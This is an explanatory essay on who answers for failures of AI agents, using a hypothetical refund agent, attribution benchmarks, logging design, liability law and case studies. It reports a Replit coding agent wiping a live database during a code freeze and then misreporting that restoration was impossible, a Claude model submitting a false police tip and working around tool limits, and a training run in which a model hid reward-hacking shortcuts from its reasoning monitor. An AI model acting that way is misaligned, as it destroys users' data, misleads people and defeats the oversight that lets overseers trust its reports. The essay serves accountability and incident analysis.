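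The harmful step was the payment, but the refund agent was acting on the evidence it had, and the first error was the summary. To test whether the summary caused the payment, the team can run the refund agent 20 times with the original summary and 20 times with "photograph too blurred to judge". If the agent pays 19 times in the first set and once in the second, the summary was the cause. If it pays 19 times in the first set and 18 in the second, the agent barely uses the summary and something else caused the payment. A single rerun would prove little, because the agent might have changed its decision even with the same summary.

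The summary format's design allowed the failure because it included no way to express doubt. The architect could have required one of three answers (damaged, undamaged or can't tell) and sent every "can't tell" case to staff.

The architect was responsible for the format, and the head of customer service was responsible for the decision to accept the losses. She relied on the architect's estimate of £500 a month. If the real figure is £5,000, the architect has to explain the estimate, and the head of customer service has to explain why nobody compared it with actual losses.

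The refunds for the 400 undamaged kettles need a different explanation. Every step followed the returns policy, so someone who looked only for a faulty step would find nothing. The refunds resulted from a design choice to accept a customer's word as proof of damage. The head of customer service was responsible for that choice because she decides who deserves a refund. The architect would answer for the lack of an alert when refunds on one product rose sharply.

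### Keeping the records without keeping too much

Storage is cheap for a retailer of this size. If each request produces 100 kilobytes of text and one in ten includes a 3-megabyte photograph, 10,000 requests a day take up 4 gigabytes. A year's requests take up about 1.5 terabytes, which would cost roughly £30 a month to store at 2p per gigabyte. Keeping only a 5% sample would save little money and lose the traces of 19 in every 20 wrong refunds.

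Privacy is a bigger problem. The traces contain names, addresses, photographs of people's kitchens and anything else customers mention. The retailer can keep personal details in a separate store linked by case number, limit who may open it, and log each access. It should also delete what it no longer needs, but deletion destroys evidence. Without the photograph, nobody could tell whether "cracked kettle" was a careless summary or a fair one. The retention period must therefore exceed the time it usually takes to discover a mistake.

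The records also need protection from people with a reason to change them, and from the agents themselves, which shouldn't have permission to edit or delete their own logs. A common method uses a hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if the data change at all. Each new record gets a fingerprint calculated from its own content and the previous fingerprint:

*h*ᵢ = H(recordᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁)

If someone alters record 500, its fingerprint no longer matches, and neither does any later one. An insider with full access could recalculate the whole chain, so the retailer should send the latest fingerprint every day to an outside party, such as its auditor. The retailer can then detect later changes, but not a record that was false when the system first wrote it.

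Deleting personal data from such a chain would normally break it. The retailer can avoid this by encrypting each customer's details with a separate key before calculating the fingerprints. Deleting the key later makes the details unreadable and leaves the chain intact.

### Can software find the faulty step?

Reading a long trace takes a person from several minutes to tens of minutes, according to earlier work cited in *ASCon* (Jiang, Ran and colleagues, 2026). That is manageable for ten mistakes a month but not for thousands of failed runs, so researchers have tried to automate the search.

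The usual starting point is *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), which introduced Who&When, a benchmark of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems in which people have marked the agent responsible and the decisive mistake. In 2025, the best methods named the right agent in 53.5% of failures (agent accuracy) but found the exact step of the mistake in only 14.2% (step accuracy).

Newer models do much better. In October 2026, Zheng, Wu and colleagues gave current models Who&When transcripts and asked them to find the mistake (*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*). Jiang and colleagues instead trained a dedicated model, ASCon, and tested it on a different dataset, TracerTraj. ASCon represents each step together with the steps around it and the role of the agent that took it.

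| Study | Dataset | Best agent accuracy | Best step accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, short runs (9 steps on average) | 66.7% (Claude Opus 5) | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Zheng and colleagues | Who&When, long runs (29 steps on average) | 82.1% (Claude Opus 5) | 39.3% (Claude Opus 4.8) |
| Jiang and colleagues | TracerTraj | 81.0% (ASCon) | 63.3% (ASCon) |

These results are less reliable than they look. The percentages for the long runs are all multiples of 1/28, which implies a test on 28 transcripts. The best step accuracy would then be 11 correct answers. ASCon's step accuracy ranged from 52.8% on coding tasks to 74.6% on maths, but it had the advantage of being trained for this task. On the same data, the general-purpose model DeepSeek-V4-Pro found the right step 32.7% of the time.

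High agent accuracy is also easier to achieve, because a system has far fewer agents than steps. The retailer's original design had only one agent, so its agent accuracy would always be 100% and the architect would learn nothing from it.

Part of the difficulty may be that models' answers leave out information the models have already computed. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activations (the numbers a model computes while it reads) of small open models. On the long runs, Qwen 7B named the right step in 7.1% of cases with the best of three prompts, while a classifier using its activations found it in 28.6%. But a retailer that rents its model over the internet can't see the activations.

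Another approach is to ask the agents that took part. In *POIROT* (Dellibarda Varela, Sendra-Arranz et al., 2026), each agent reviewed its own behaviour and then voted privately on the source of the fault. This beat a single outside evaluator in all nine combinations of model and benchmark, by as much as 50 percentage points. When the agents read each other's reviews before voting, they tended to agree on the same source, often the wrong one. Letting them question each other didn't recover the lost accuracy and took much more computation.

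Some failures have no single faulty message. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) argues that methods which examine one agent at a time miss errors that appear only across the whole run, such as two agents working from inconsistent information. Its method first checks the full trace for each known type of error, then looks for the agent responsible. This suits coordination failures better, but the method still has to choose from a list of agents. For the unintended vouchers, naming either agent would be misleading, since both were following their instructions.

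None of these methods is good enough to support blame. Even the method with the best step accuracy in the table is wrong in more than a third of cases. A perfect score would still answer only the first question, because the decision to use a one-line summary isn't a step in the trace. POIROT's list of possible sources includes people and hardware, but a person who supplied bad input is usually not the person who designed the system. The methods are more useful for choosing which steps an investigator should read first. The team can then test a suspect step with reruns.

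### Why written reasoning is incomplete evidence

A reasoning model's intermediate steps may not fully explain what it did. The refund agent's trace might include the sentence "The photograph confirms the damage, so a refund is appropriate." That reasoning may have driven the decision, but the model generated the sentence in the same way as the rest of its output, and it may have left out other factors that affected the action.

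An accident at Google shows how the two can come apart. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) discusses a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a good score without properly doing the task. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results:

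- Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning.
- Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%.
- The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Someone who read only the reasoning would have concluded that the model was improving. If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to about 46. In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty is the likely cause of the omissions.

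This was one small run, and the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end, so the reasoning is worth recording. But customers can't easily tell whether something similar happened to the model they use. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a fraction of the company's training runs had accidentally used the model's reasoning. Anthropic tries to avoid this because models might learn to hide how they actually reason.

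An investigator can treat the agent's reasoning as a lead and check it against other records. If the reasoning contains "no earlier refund" but the order lookup lists one, the lookup is the better evidence. The customer's angry tone may have had an effect even if it doesn't appear in the reasoning, so the team can rerun the case with a polite message and compare the results.

### Replit's deleted database

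In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. According to his posts, he had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then ran a command that wiped the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. It also told him he couldn't restore the data, but he tried and the restore worked.

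Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data and wrote that this "should never be possible". He said Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones and was working on a mode in which the agent could plan without changing code.

The destructive command caused the loss. It was possible because the agent could reach live data while developing the application and the freeze existed only as an instruction. Replit was responsible for both design choices, and Masad's planned changes addressed them directly. Lemkin chose to put real data in the application, but he had no way to enforce the freeze.

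When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent answered that it had "panicked" after seeing empty query results. This answer, widely repeated in news reports, is poor evidence of the cause, because the model composed it afterwards from the conversation so far, and the same agent had just been wrong about the restore. A full trace would be more useful. It would show, for instance, whether the instruction to freeze was still in the text the model received when it issued the command. An instruction that had dropped out of a long conversation would need a different remedy from one that the model received but did not follow.

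### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) described several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude models had run commands on an outside server, submitted a sensitive form, reached restricted data and got around limits on a web-access tool. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

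Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. The model submitted a message claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene, although the site gave no description of the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the message and summarises the model's instructions. They prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

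Several accounts together give the timeline:

1. On 18 July, the model submitted the tip.
2. On 28 September, Anthropic found it in its own test logs, according to Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026).
3. On 7 October, Anthropic told the police. They then found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam and never forwarded, as Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.
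4. On 9 October, Anthropic published its account.

The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". On these dates, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to notify the police, so most of the delay came before it knew. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) describes the criticism as being about how long the company took to report the tip. If Anthropic had deleted its logs after 30 days, the record of the tip would have been gone before the company found it.

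The logs were evidently easier to keep than to search. On 31 August, Anthropic had acknowledged that it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of evaluation transcripts, after the fact. Its searches for a more serious problem, models gaining unauthorised access to outside systems, also show that evidence can sit in the records unnoticed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a first scan of about 141,000 transcripts, which found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first filter for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed.

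That larger search found no other cases of similar or worse severity. Anthropic published this result 19 days before it found the police tip. The two findings are compatible because the company considers the October behaviours much less severe than unauthorised access. But the police could reasonably care more about a false witness statement than that ranking implies, and the impact was low partly because of a spam filter that Anthropic didn't control.

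Submitting the form caused this failure. Anthropic attributes most of the behaviours in its report to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task as given. That doesn't explain the tip very well, since filling in a form was a natural way to carry out the task. The more important design choices were to send a model to random live websites with orders to act there, and to let it judge whether a false tip counted as destructive. Code that blocked form submissions wouldn't have relied on that judgement.

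Anthropic answered publicly for those choices as a company. Identifying the person or team responsible would require internal records of who approved live access and who decided that reviewing a sample was enough. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It has also begun changing its training to make the behaviour less likely.

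## How organisations, contracts and law assign responsibility

Anthropic answered for the false police tip as a company, and the retailer could do the same for its 400 kettle refunds. That would still leave open whether any individual deserves blame for an action nobody chose or predicted, who has to pay for it, and whether the architect could be fired or lose a lawsuit over it.

### The responsibility gap

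The best-known argument that nobody may deserve the blame is the one Matthias made in *The responsibility gap* (2004). It goes like this:

1. It is fair to hold people responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the manual describes what the machine will do. An operator who follows it can predict the result, and so answers for it. If the machine departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers.
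3. A machine that learns while it operates changes its own rules, so neither the operator nor the manufacturer can predict what it will do.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody had enough control to be responsible.

One of Matthias's examples is an office lift system that learns from the building's traffic. One day it leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The manufacturer may be able to prove that the learning method eventually minimises average waiting times, but could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't close.

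The refund agent doesn't quite fit the third step. Its model is fixed at one version, and it learns nothing from customers unless the architect gives it a shared memory. But the architect can't predict the agent's individual actions, so the argument still applies if it depends on unpredictability rather than learning.

The usual reply is that people can control a risk without controlling each outcome. The lift manufacturer could foresee that a system that learns by trial and error would sometimes leave people stranded, even if it couldn't foresee that executive's wait. Matthias himself calls errors an unavoidable feature of such learning. The manufacturer could have added a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited three minutes. Similarly, the architect can use tests to estimate how many wrong refunds to expect, though not which customers will get them. An executive who then approves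 the launch has accepted those mistakes, much as an airline that overbooks has accepted that it will turn some passengers away.

Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, where he allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts if the manual didn't properly disclose the dangers. He treats this as a separate point, and adds that there may have been no safer system to choose. A company deciding whether to deploy an agent usually does have a safer choice, so responsibility for that decision is hard to treat as a side issue. The retailer could have used the fixed workflow or kept the work with its staff.

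The reply covers only mistakes whose type and rough frequency someone could have discovered. The voucher problem qualifies, but an interaction too rare to show up in a joint test may not. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for such a failure, but someone should still explain it and someone has to bear the cost. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the gap look wider than it is. Courts and insurers often make companies pay for harm without deciding that anyone was morally at fault.

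### Many hands and moral crumple zones

When many people contribute to a failure, it can be hard to hold any of them responsible, even if the failure was foreseeable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* describes how assigning responsibility gets harder as work spreads across people and technical components that affect each other. In the voucher case, customer service wrote one agent's instructions, marketing wrote the other's, the architect connected them, and an executive approved both projects. Each can truthfully say that their own part worked as intended.

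Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a "Downstream Principle" for tracing responsibility through such a chain. Under this principle, whoever accepts something is responsible for it, because they could have refused. If a model proposes a refund and the agent's software accepts the proposal and pays, the agent's owner is therefore responsible, however bad the proposal was.

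This works well for the retailer and its model provider, but less well for users, to whom Burgess gives the final responsibility for choosing to use the service. A customer with a cracked kettle has little choice if the agent is the only way to reach the retailer. However, Burgess accepts that blame can shift towards anyone who ran an agent under negligent policies.

In practice, the person closest to a failure often gets the blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone is a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it, and blaming them protects the technology.

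Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor core, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded that there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted.

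The press blamed human error in its headlines. The presidential commission found systemic problems but still contrasted good equipment with human failures. The plant's managers had known for weeks about trouble with a clogged pipe, and had told workers to take shortcuts when testing valves. The operators did make mistakes, but other people had created the conditions for them.

Elish also discusses the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 with a safety driver at the wheel. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had assessed risks poorly and supervised its drivers badly. Someone can be partly at fault and still get more than a fair share of the blame.

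At the retailer, the most likely crumple zone is a refund reviewer. When the queue is too long for nine reviewers, one of them will eventually approve an obvious fraud. The trace will show who approved the payment, but not who decided that nine reviewers were enough.

The architect is harder to see as a victim, because they chose the agent's permissions and checks. For example, an architect who forgot to limit refunds to the price paid can't avoid responsibility by blaming the model's unpredictability, because the limit would have worked whatever the model did.

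### When the architect warned and was overruled

Suppose the architect had foreseen the kettle fraud and, before the launch, warned the head of customer service in writing that the agent would accept a customer's word as proof of damage, that the trick could spread online, and that it might cost £15,000 before anyone noticed. The architect proposed pausing automatic refunds on any product after 20 in a day. The head of customer service refused because her staff couldn't review the pauses during the Christmas rush. An executive backed her, and the fraud then cost £16,000.

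The people with the power to prevent the loss read a quite accurate prediction of it and took the risk, so there is no responsibility gap here. They may have been right to take it, if the pauses would have cost more in lost sales. But the decision was theirs, and blaming the architect for it would create a moral crumple zone.

Wang and Liu (2026), in *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, separate doing the work from having the authority to accept the remaining risk, and ask whether anyone can override that authority. This helps to check who made such a decision. A chart of roles may not settle the question, because it can label the architect "accountable" without showing who makes the final decision. If the launch had needed the architect's approval and nobody could waive it, the architect would have shared responsibility for accepting the risk, but here the architect could only advise.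 Wang and Liu's framework concerns changes to software and still needs testing in real organisations, but this distinction is useful on its own.

The architect still has some things to answer for after being overruled:

- **The quality of the warning.** It should reach someone with the authority to act, in time, with an estimate of the loss and a remedy. "Fraud is possible" would have given the executive nothing to decide.
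- **Anything still within the architect's power.** If the architect could have set a daily cap on refunds without asking anyone, the refusal of the alert doesn't explain why there was no cap.
- **Unrelated faults.** A warning about fraud doesn't excuse a missing idempotency key.

If a warning freed architects from all responsibility, they would warn about every risk, and executives would stop reading the warnings. A risk committee should therefore ask whether a given warning stood out from the others.

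It also matters who bears the loss. The retailer is entitled to risk its own £16,000. If the architect had instead warned that the agent was rejecting valid claims, customers who never agreed to the risk would have borne the loss. An architect overruled on that point would have more reason to go to the risk committee or refuse to sign the release, and would find it harder to defend carrying on as before.

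### What a group of architects and researchers concluded

The focus group run by van Heesch and colleagues took up the same questions in July 2026. Its 22 architects, developers and researchers met for 90 minutes at EuroPLoP, a conference on software design patterns held in Germany. The group strongly agreed that a human must be accountable. One participant said, "It should never be 'the AI did it'", and another, taking a lawyer's perspective, wanted "one human who is accountable and who I can punish".

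The group was less confident that one person could answer for a very large system. One participant thought people wouldn't accept it. The remaining options were for the company that supplies the AI to pay for the damage, or for the organisation to employ enough people to oversee the system properly.

One difficulty is that people may stop understanding the systems they answer for. The group called this "cognitive debt", meaning the knowledge people lose when they accept an AI's decisions without thinking them through. An architect with enough of it would be formally accountable for a system they couldn't explain. Another participant replied that it is acceptable not to know how a component works internally, provided it is contained and someone can measure its behaviour. That standard suits the refund agent well, because the architect can state its payment limits and measure its error rate.

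The discussion was about agents that build software. A developer can test the code an agent writes before releasing it, and participants tied accountability closely to having checked the work. However, nobody checks most of the refund agent's payments before they happen. The principle that a human must answer for what an agent does probably applies here too, but that person would have to defend the system of checks instead of claiming to have approved each action.

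The agreement also comes from a small and unusual group. Of the 18 participants who described their backgrounds, 12 were academics and 6 worked in industry, and only one rated their own architecture skills as expert. The researchers summarised a conversation without taking a vote, although five participants later confirmed the findings.

### How people divide blame in experiments

Members of the public seem quite willing to accept that an AI caused harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments with participants from Britain and the United States. Each participant read a story in which someone's interaction with an AI system ended with hacked bank accounts and millions of dollars in losses, then rated how much each party was to blame, from 0 to 100.

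| Story | User | AI | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user orders the AI to hack accounts | 87 | 47 | Not mentioned |
| The user asks for money and the AI decides to hack | 50 | 74 | Not mentioned |
| The user orders the hacking, and the developer had ignored worrying test results | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| The AI decides to hack, and the developer had skipped proper security tests | 36 | 68 | 82 |

When the user asked only for money and the AI decided to hack, participants blamed the AI more than the user. Letting the AI choose its own goal as well hardly changed the ratings. But participants judged humans more harshly for the same conduct. When the researchers swapped the roles, so that an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack, the person's blame rating averaged 94, compared with 74 for an AI that made the same decision.

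The last row matters most for people who build agents. The developer received the most blame despite being far from the harmful act. Compared with the version without a developer, the AI's rating barely changed and the user received less blame, even though the story now said he had left the AI unsupervised while he went shopping.

Blame for the user also fell, from 50 to 28, when the researchers described the AI as two components, a language model that planned and a tool that acted. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total. People may therefore go easier on the humans involved when they hear about more technical parts. A risk committee looking at a diagram of ten components could make the same mistake, so it should ask what each person decided before it discusses how the components interacted.

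These results show how people feel about a fictional crime, which is quite different from a wrong refund. The developer was careless in both stories, so the experiments can't show how much blame a careful developer would receive. None of the stories included a company that had built an agent on someone else's model, or an employee who had warned about the danger. The ratings do suggest that the public will blame whoever skipped the tests, not just the user. Carro and Lagnado note that legal decisions about causes often rest on common sense, so this tendency could influence courts too.

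### Moving the risk by contract

Blame doesn't determine who pays. Between companies, that depends largely on the contract, and standard contracts for AI tools favour the supplier. *Accountable Agents in Software Engineering* compares 14 policy documents for nine coding tools, as they stood in February 2026. Besides leaving users responsible for checking the output, the documents use several devices to move risk:

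- **Disclaimers.** Anthropic's consumer terms provide the service "as is" and at the user's own risk. They explicitly cover "Actions", which include operating software and interacting with other systems.
- **Liability caps.** The same terms limit Anthropic's total liability to the amount the user paid or $100, whichever is greater. A developer who had paid $60 and lost data worth $50,000 could recover $100 at most.
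- **Indemnities from the user.** Replit, Cursor and JetBrains require users to cover the company's losses from certain claims, such as claims about what a user submitted.
- **Conditional protection for the user.** OpenAI offers business customers an indemnity for some claims about output, but not if they disabled or ignored relevant safety, filtering or citation features. It excludes test versions of its services altogether.

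That last condition gives the architect a reason to read the contract, because switching off a filter to make the agent faster could also remove the company's legal protection. But indemnities for AI output typically cover only copyright and similar claims, so they wouldn't reimburse the retailer for wrong refunds.

The study covers public, standard terms, some of them written for consumers. A large retailer could negotiate a higher liability cap, notice before the provider withdraws a model, or access to the provider's logs after an incident. Negotiated contracts are usually confidential, and the study didn't examine any, so it doesn't show how often customers get these terms. A small retailer with little bargaining power will probably get terms closer to the standard ones.

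The study also describes the terms without testing whether courts would enforce them. English law, for example, lets a court reject some exclusions in a business's standard terms if they are unreasonable.

The retailer's contract with the provider doesn't bind the customer. She can still claim her £40 from the retailer, which may be unable to recover it from the provider. The company that deploys the agent is therefore the most likely to bear the loss. In the kettle case, even a generous contract wouldn't have helped the retailer, because the provider hadn't broken any promise.

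### Air Canada's chatbot

The clearest ruling on a company's liability to its customers is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but Air Canada refused the reduction.

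Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It held that the company was responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a chatbot or an ordinary page, and that customers didn't have to check one part of the site against another.

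The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt, its customer, a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make sure its chatbot was accurate, and Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. The tribunal awarded C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions don't bind other courts. The airline also provided no information about how its chatbot worked, and the chatbot only gave advice, whereas the refund agent moves money. But the airline's failed argument was general, and a retailer that blamed its agent for wrongly refusing a refund would probably fail too.

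The architect's work can help a company meet the standard of reasonable care. A retailer that could produce its test results, policy checks and records of corrected errors would have a better defence than Air Canada, which offered little evidence. No employee was a party to the case, and the tribunal did not need to ask who had designed the chatbot.

### Duties under the EU AI Act

If the retailer sells to customers in the European Union, the EU AI Act may apply to its agent. The Act assigns duties to organisations by role. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. A retailer that builds its own refund agent on a rented model is both a provider and a deployer. The company that supplies the model has separate duties as a provider of a general-purpose model. An architect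 acting as an employee is neither a provider nor a deployer under the Act.

Most of the Act's detailed duties concern "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and assessing credit as examples. The Act doesn't list refunds for ordinary purchases as high-risk, so the agent almost certainly falls outside that category. This could change if the retailer also let the agent decide which customers may buy on credit.

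The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems.

| Duty | Applies from | Does it cover the refund agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Support the AI literacy of staff who use the system | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since July 2026 | Yes |
| Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI | 2 August 2026 | Yes, unless it is obvious |
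| Rules for high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment | 2 December 2027 | No, unless its job changes |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 | No |

The high-risk rules were postponed partly because there was a lack of technical standards for complying with them. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one of the standards by October 2026. The law firm Cobalt warns companies not to assume that the postponement covers the transparency duties, which already apply.

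The high-risk rules still matter to architects because they divide human oversight between the provider and the deployer. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can understand its limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. A company would struggle to show that it had met these duties if its reviewer had 30 seconds per case and no power to pause payments.

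Article 17 also requires the provider's quality system to set out the responsibilities of managers and other staff. This comes close to requiring providers to address the problem of many hands, but lets them decide how. Breaches of the provider, deployer or transparency duties can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The organisation with the duty pays these fines, and the Act doesn't make an employed architect personally liable for them.

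The high-risk rules will apply to most systems launched before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Companies often replace the models and instructions in agents that are already running, and it isn't clear which replacements will count as significant design changes.

### Injury from a defective product

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (EU) 2024/2853 expressly treats software as a product and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Unlike the claim against Air Canada, a claim under the directive doesn't require proof that the company was careless. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if a company doesn't.

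The directive's preamble comes close to answering Matthias directly when it says that a manufacturer that designs a product with "the ability to develop unexpected behaviour" should remain liable for the harm that behaviour causes. The manufacturer still has a defence if scientific and technical knowledge at the time couldn't have revealed the defect, though countries may restrict it. That defence would be unlikely to succeed if the company's architect could have found the problem by running two agents together for an afternoon.

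However, only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the loss of data they don't use professionally. An unpaid refund is a purely financial loss, so it doesn't qualify.

A claim is more plausible if the retailer's agent tells a customer that her cracked kettle is safe to use and the kettle then scalds her. A court would still have to decide whether the agent is a product, and whether its bad advice is a defect in the software or only information, which the directive doesn't count as a product. If the directive does apply, no contract term can remove the company's liability to the injured person.

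### Singapore's voluntary framework

Singapore's framework for agentic AI, which IMDA published in January 2026, is more specific about agents than either EU law but creates no new legal liability. Under it, organisations should limit an agent's risks before deployment, make humans meaningfully accountable, use technical controls, and help users act responsibly.

IMDA's guidance first assigns responsibility within the organisation. Leaders set the agent's goals and limits, product teams design, test and monitor it, and security staff and users also have responsibilities. IMDA also advises organisations to choose the points at which a person must approve an action, and to check regularly whether that approval is effective. For the retailer, this would mean naming who accepts the £100 threshold and who tests the reviewers.

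A voluntary framework can still have legal effects. A claimant might cite it as evidence of what a careful company would have done, although a court wouldn't have to agree.

### What an employed architect risks personally

The company's liability is separate from the architect's. The retailer's prices are in pounds, so English law is a reasonable example. A customer would normally claim against the retailer, which sold her the kettle and has the money to pay. Employers are also generally liable for harm their employees negligently cause in the course of their work. The consequences for the architect come mainly through their employment.

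The retailer could discipline or dismiss an architect for serious carelessness, such as launching the agent without testing the payment limit. In theory, it could also try to recover its losses from the architect. In *Lister v Romford Ice and Cold Storage* (1957), a lorry driver injured his father, a fellow employee, by reversing carelessly. The employer's insurer compensated the father and then sued the driver in the employer's name. The House of Lords held that the driver had broken his duty to his employer to take reasonable care, and had to pay. Such claims are rare, partly because British insurers later agreed not to pursue them without evidence of collusion or wilful misconduct.

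An outsider could also sue the architect directly for negligence, though this is difficult when the loss is only financial. The claimant usually has to show that the architect personally took on responsibility towards them. In *Merrett v Babb* (2001), the Court of Appeal held an employed surveyor, whose employer had gone bankrupt, personally liable to a house buyer for a careless valuation. An architect who never meets customers or gives them professional advice is at much less risk. The risk is greater if a design injures someone, because a claim for physical injury doesn't require the same kind of relationship.

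Professional codes create duties but have weak sanctions. The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics (2018) obliges computing professionals to report signs of risks that might cause harm. If their leaders don't act, whistleblowing may be necessary under the code, after careful assessment. The code therefore supports an architect who keeps objecting to an agent that rejects valid claims. But software architects in Britain don't need a licence, so one who loses membership of a professional body can still work.

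Independent architects are more exposed to legal claims than employees. Their contracts may promise a certain standard of work, and the retailer can sue them if the design falls short. They therefore often carry professional indemnity insurance, and should check whether it covers agents that make payments.

If the architect who warned about the kettles were accused of carelessness or dismissed over the loss, a dated warning would be strong evidence in their defence. But if the architect had warned that the agent was dangerous and then, to meet a deadline, declared it safe, the warning would prove that they knew of the danger. A dismissed architect may lose access to the decision record, so it helps if the risk committee keeps a copy.

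## Weighing capability, performance and risk

An architect can nearly always make an agent safer by letting it do less. If staff decided every refund, the agent would never pay a wrong one, but the retailer would have little reason to run it. How much freedom to allow the agent depends on how much harm its mistakes would do and how much would be lost by preventing them.

### What 35 developers at IBM did about risk

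Lee, He and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams for *The Perils of Agency*. All had worked on reducing the risks of an agent that people use directly, most often in customer support or IT. The developers discussed the risks that concerned them most, ranked five that applied to their own product, and mapped one risk's causes, consequences and controls.

| Risk | Developers who raised it, out of 35 |
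|---|---|
| Inaccurate results | 19 |
| Actions that are hard to explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of personal data or company secrets | 14 |
| Damage to connected tools and data | 10 |
| Breaking the instructions that limit the agent | 8 |
| Behaviour that is hard to reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |
| Errors that build up across components | 7 |
| Delays that build up across components | 4 |
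| Unauthorised use of the agent | 3 |

These counts show what came up in conversation, so they don't rank the dangers. A developer who had already solved a problem might not have mentioned it.

The developers ranked risks mostly by how much they would hurt the product. They considered the quality of the agent's work (14 of 35), whether people would use it (13), failures in live use (12), regulation (11) and current business goals (9). One ranked leaks of ID numbers highly because clients always worry about them. Another put off dealing with the risk that users would trust the agent too much, because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". The developers gave little attention to job losses or the privacy of the agent's own users.

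Controls also had to compete for time and money. Of the 35 developers, 22 mentioned the engineering work, 12 a loss of performance, 10 competing business priorities and 9 deadlines.

The controls developers chose often made the product less agentic. Fifteen developers restricted the agent to predetermined actions, responses or formats, eight limited its tools, seven required a person's approval and five gave it easier tasks. One developer replaced a keyword search with an agent that wrote its own queries. The agent handled more kinds of question but was less repeatable, and the product now runs as a "predefined workflow". Another developer said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

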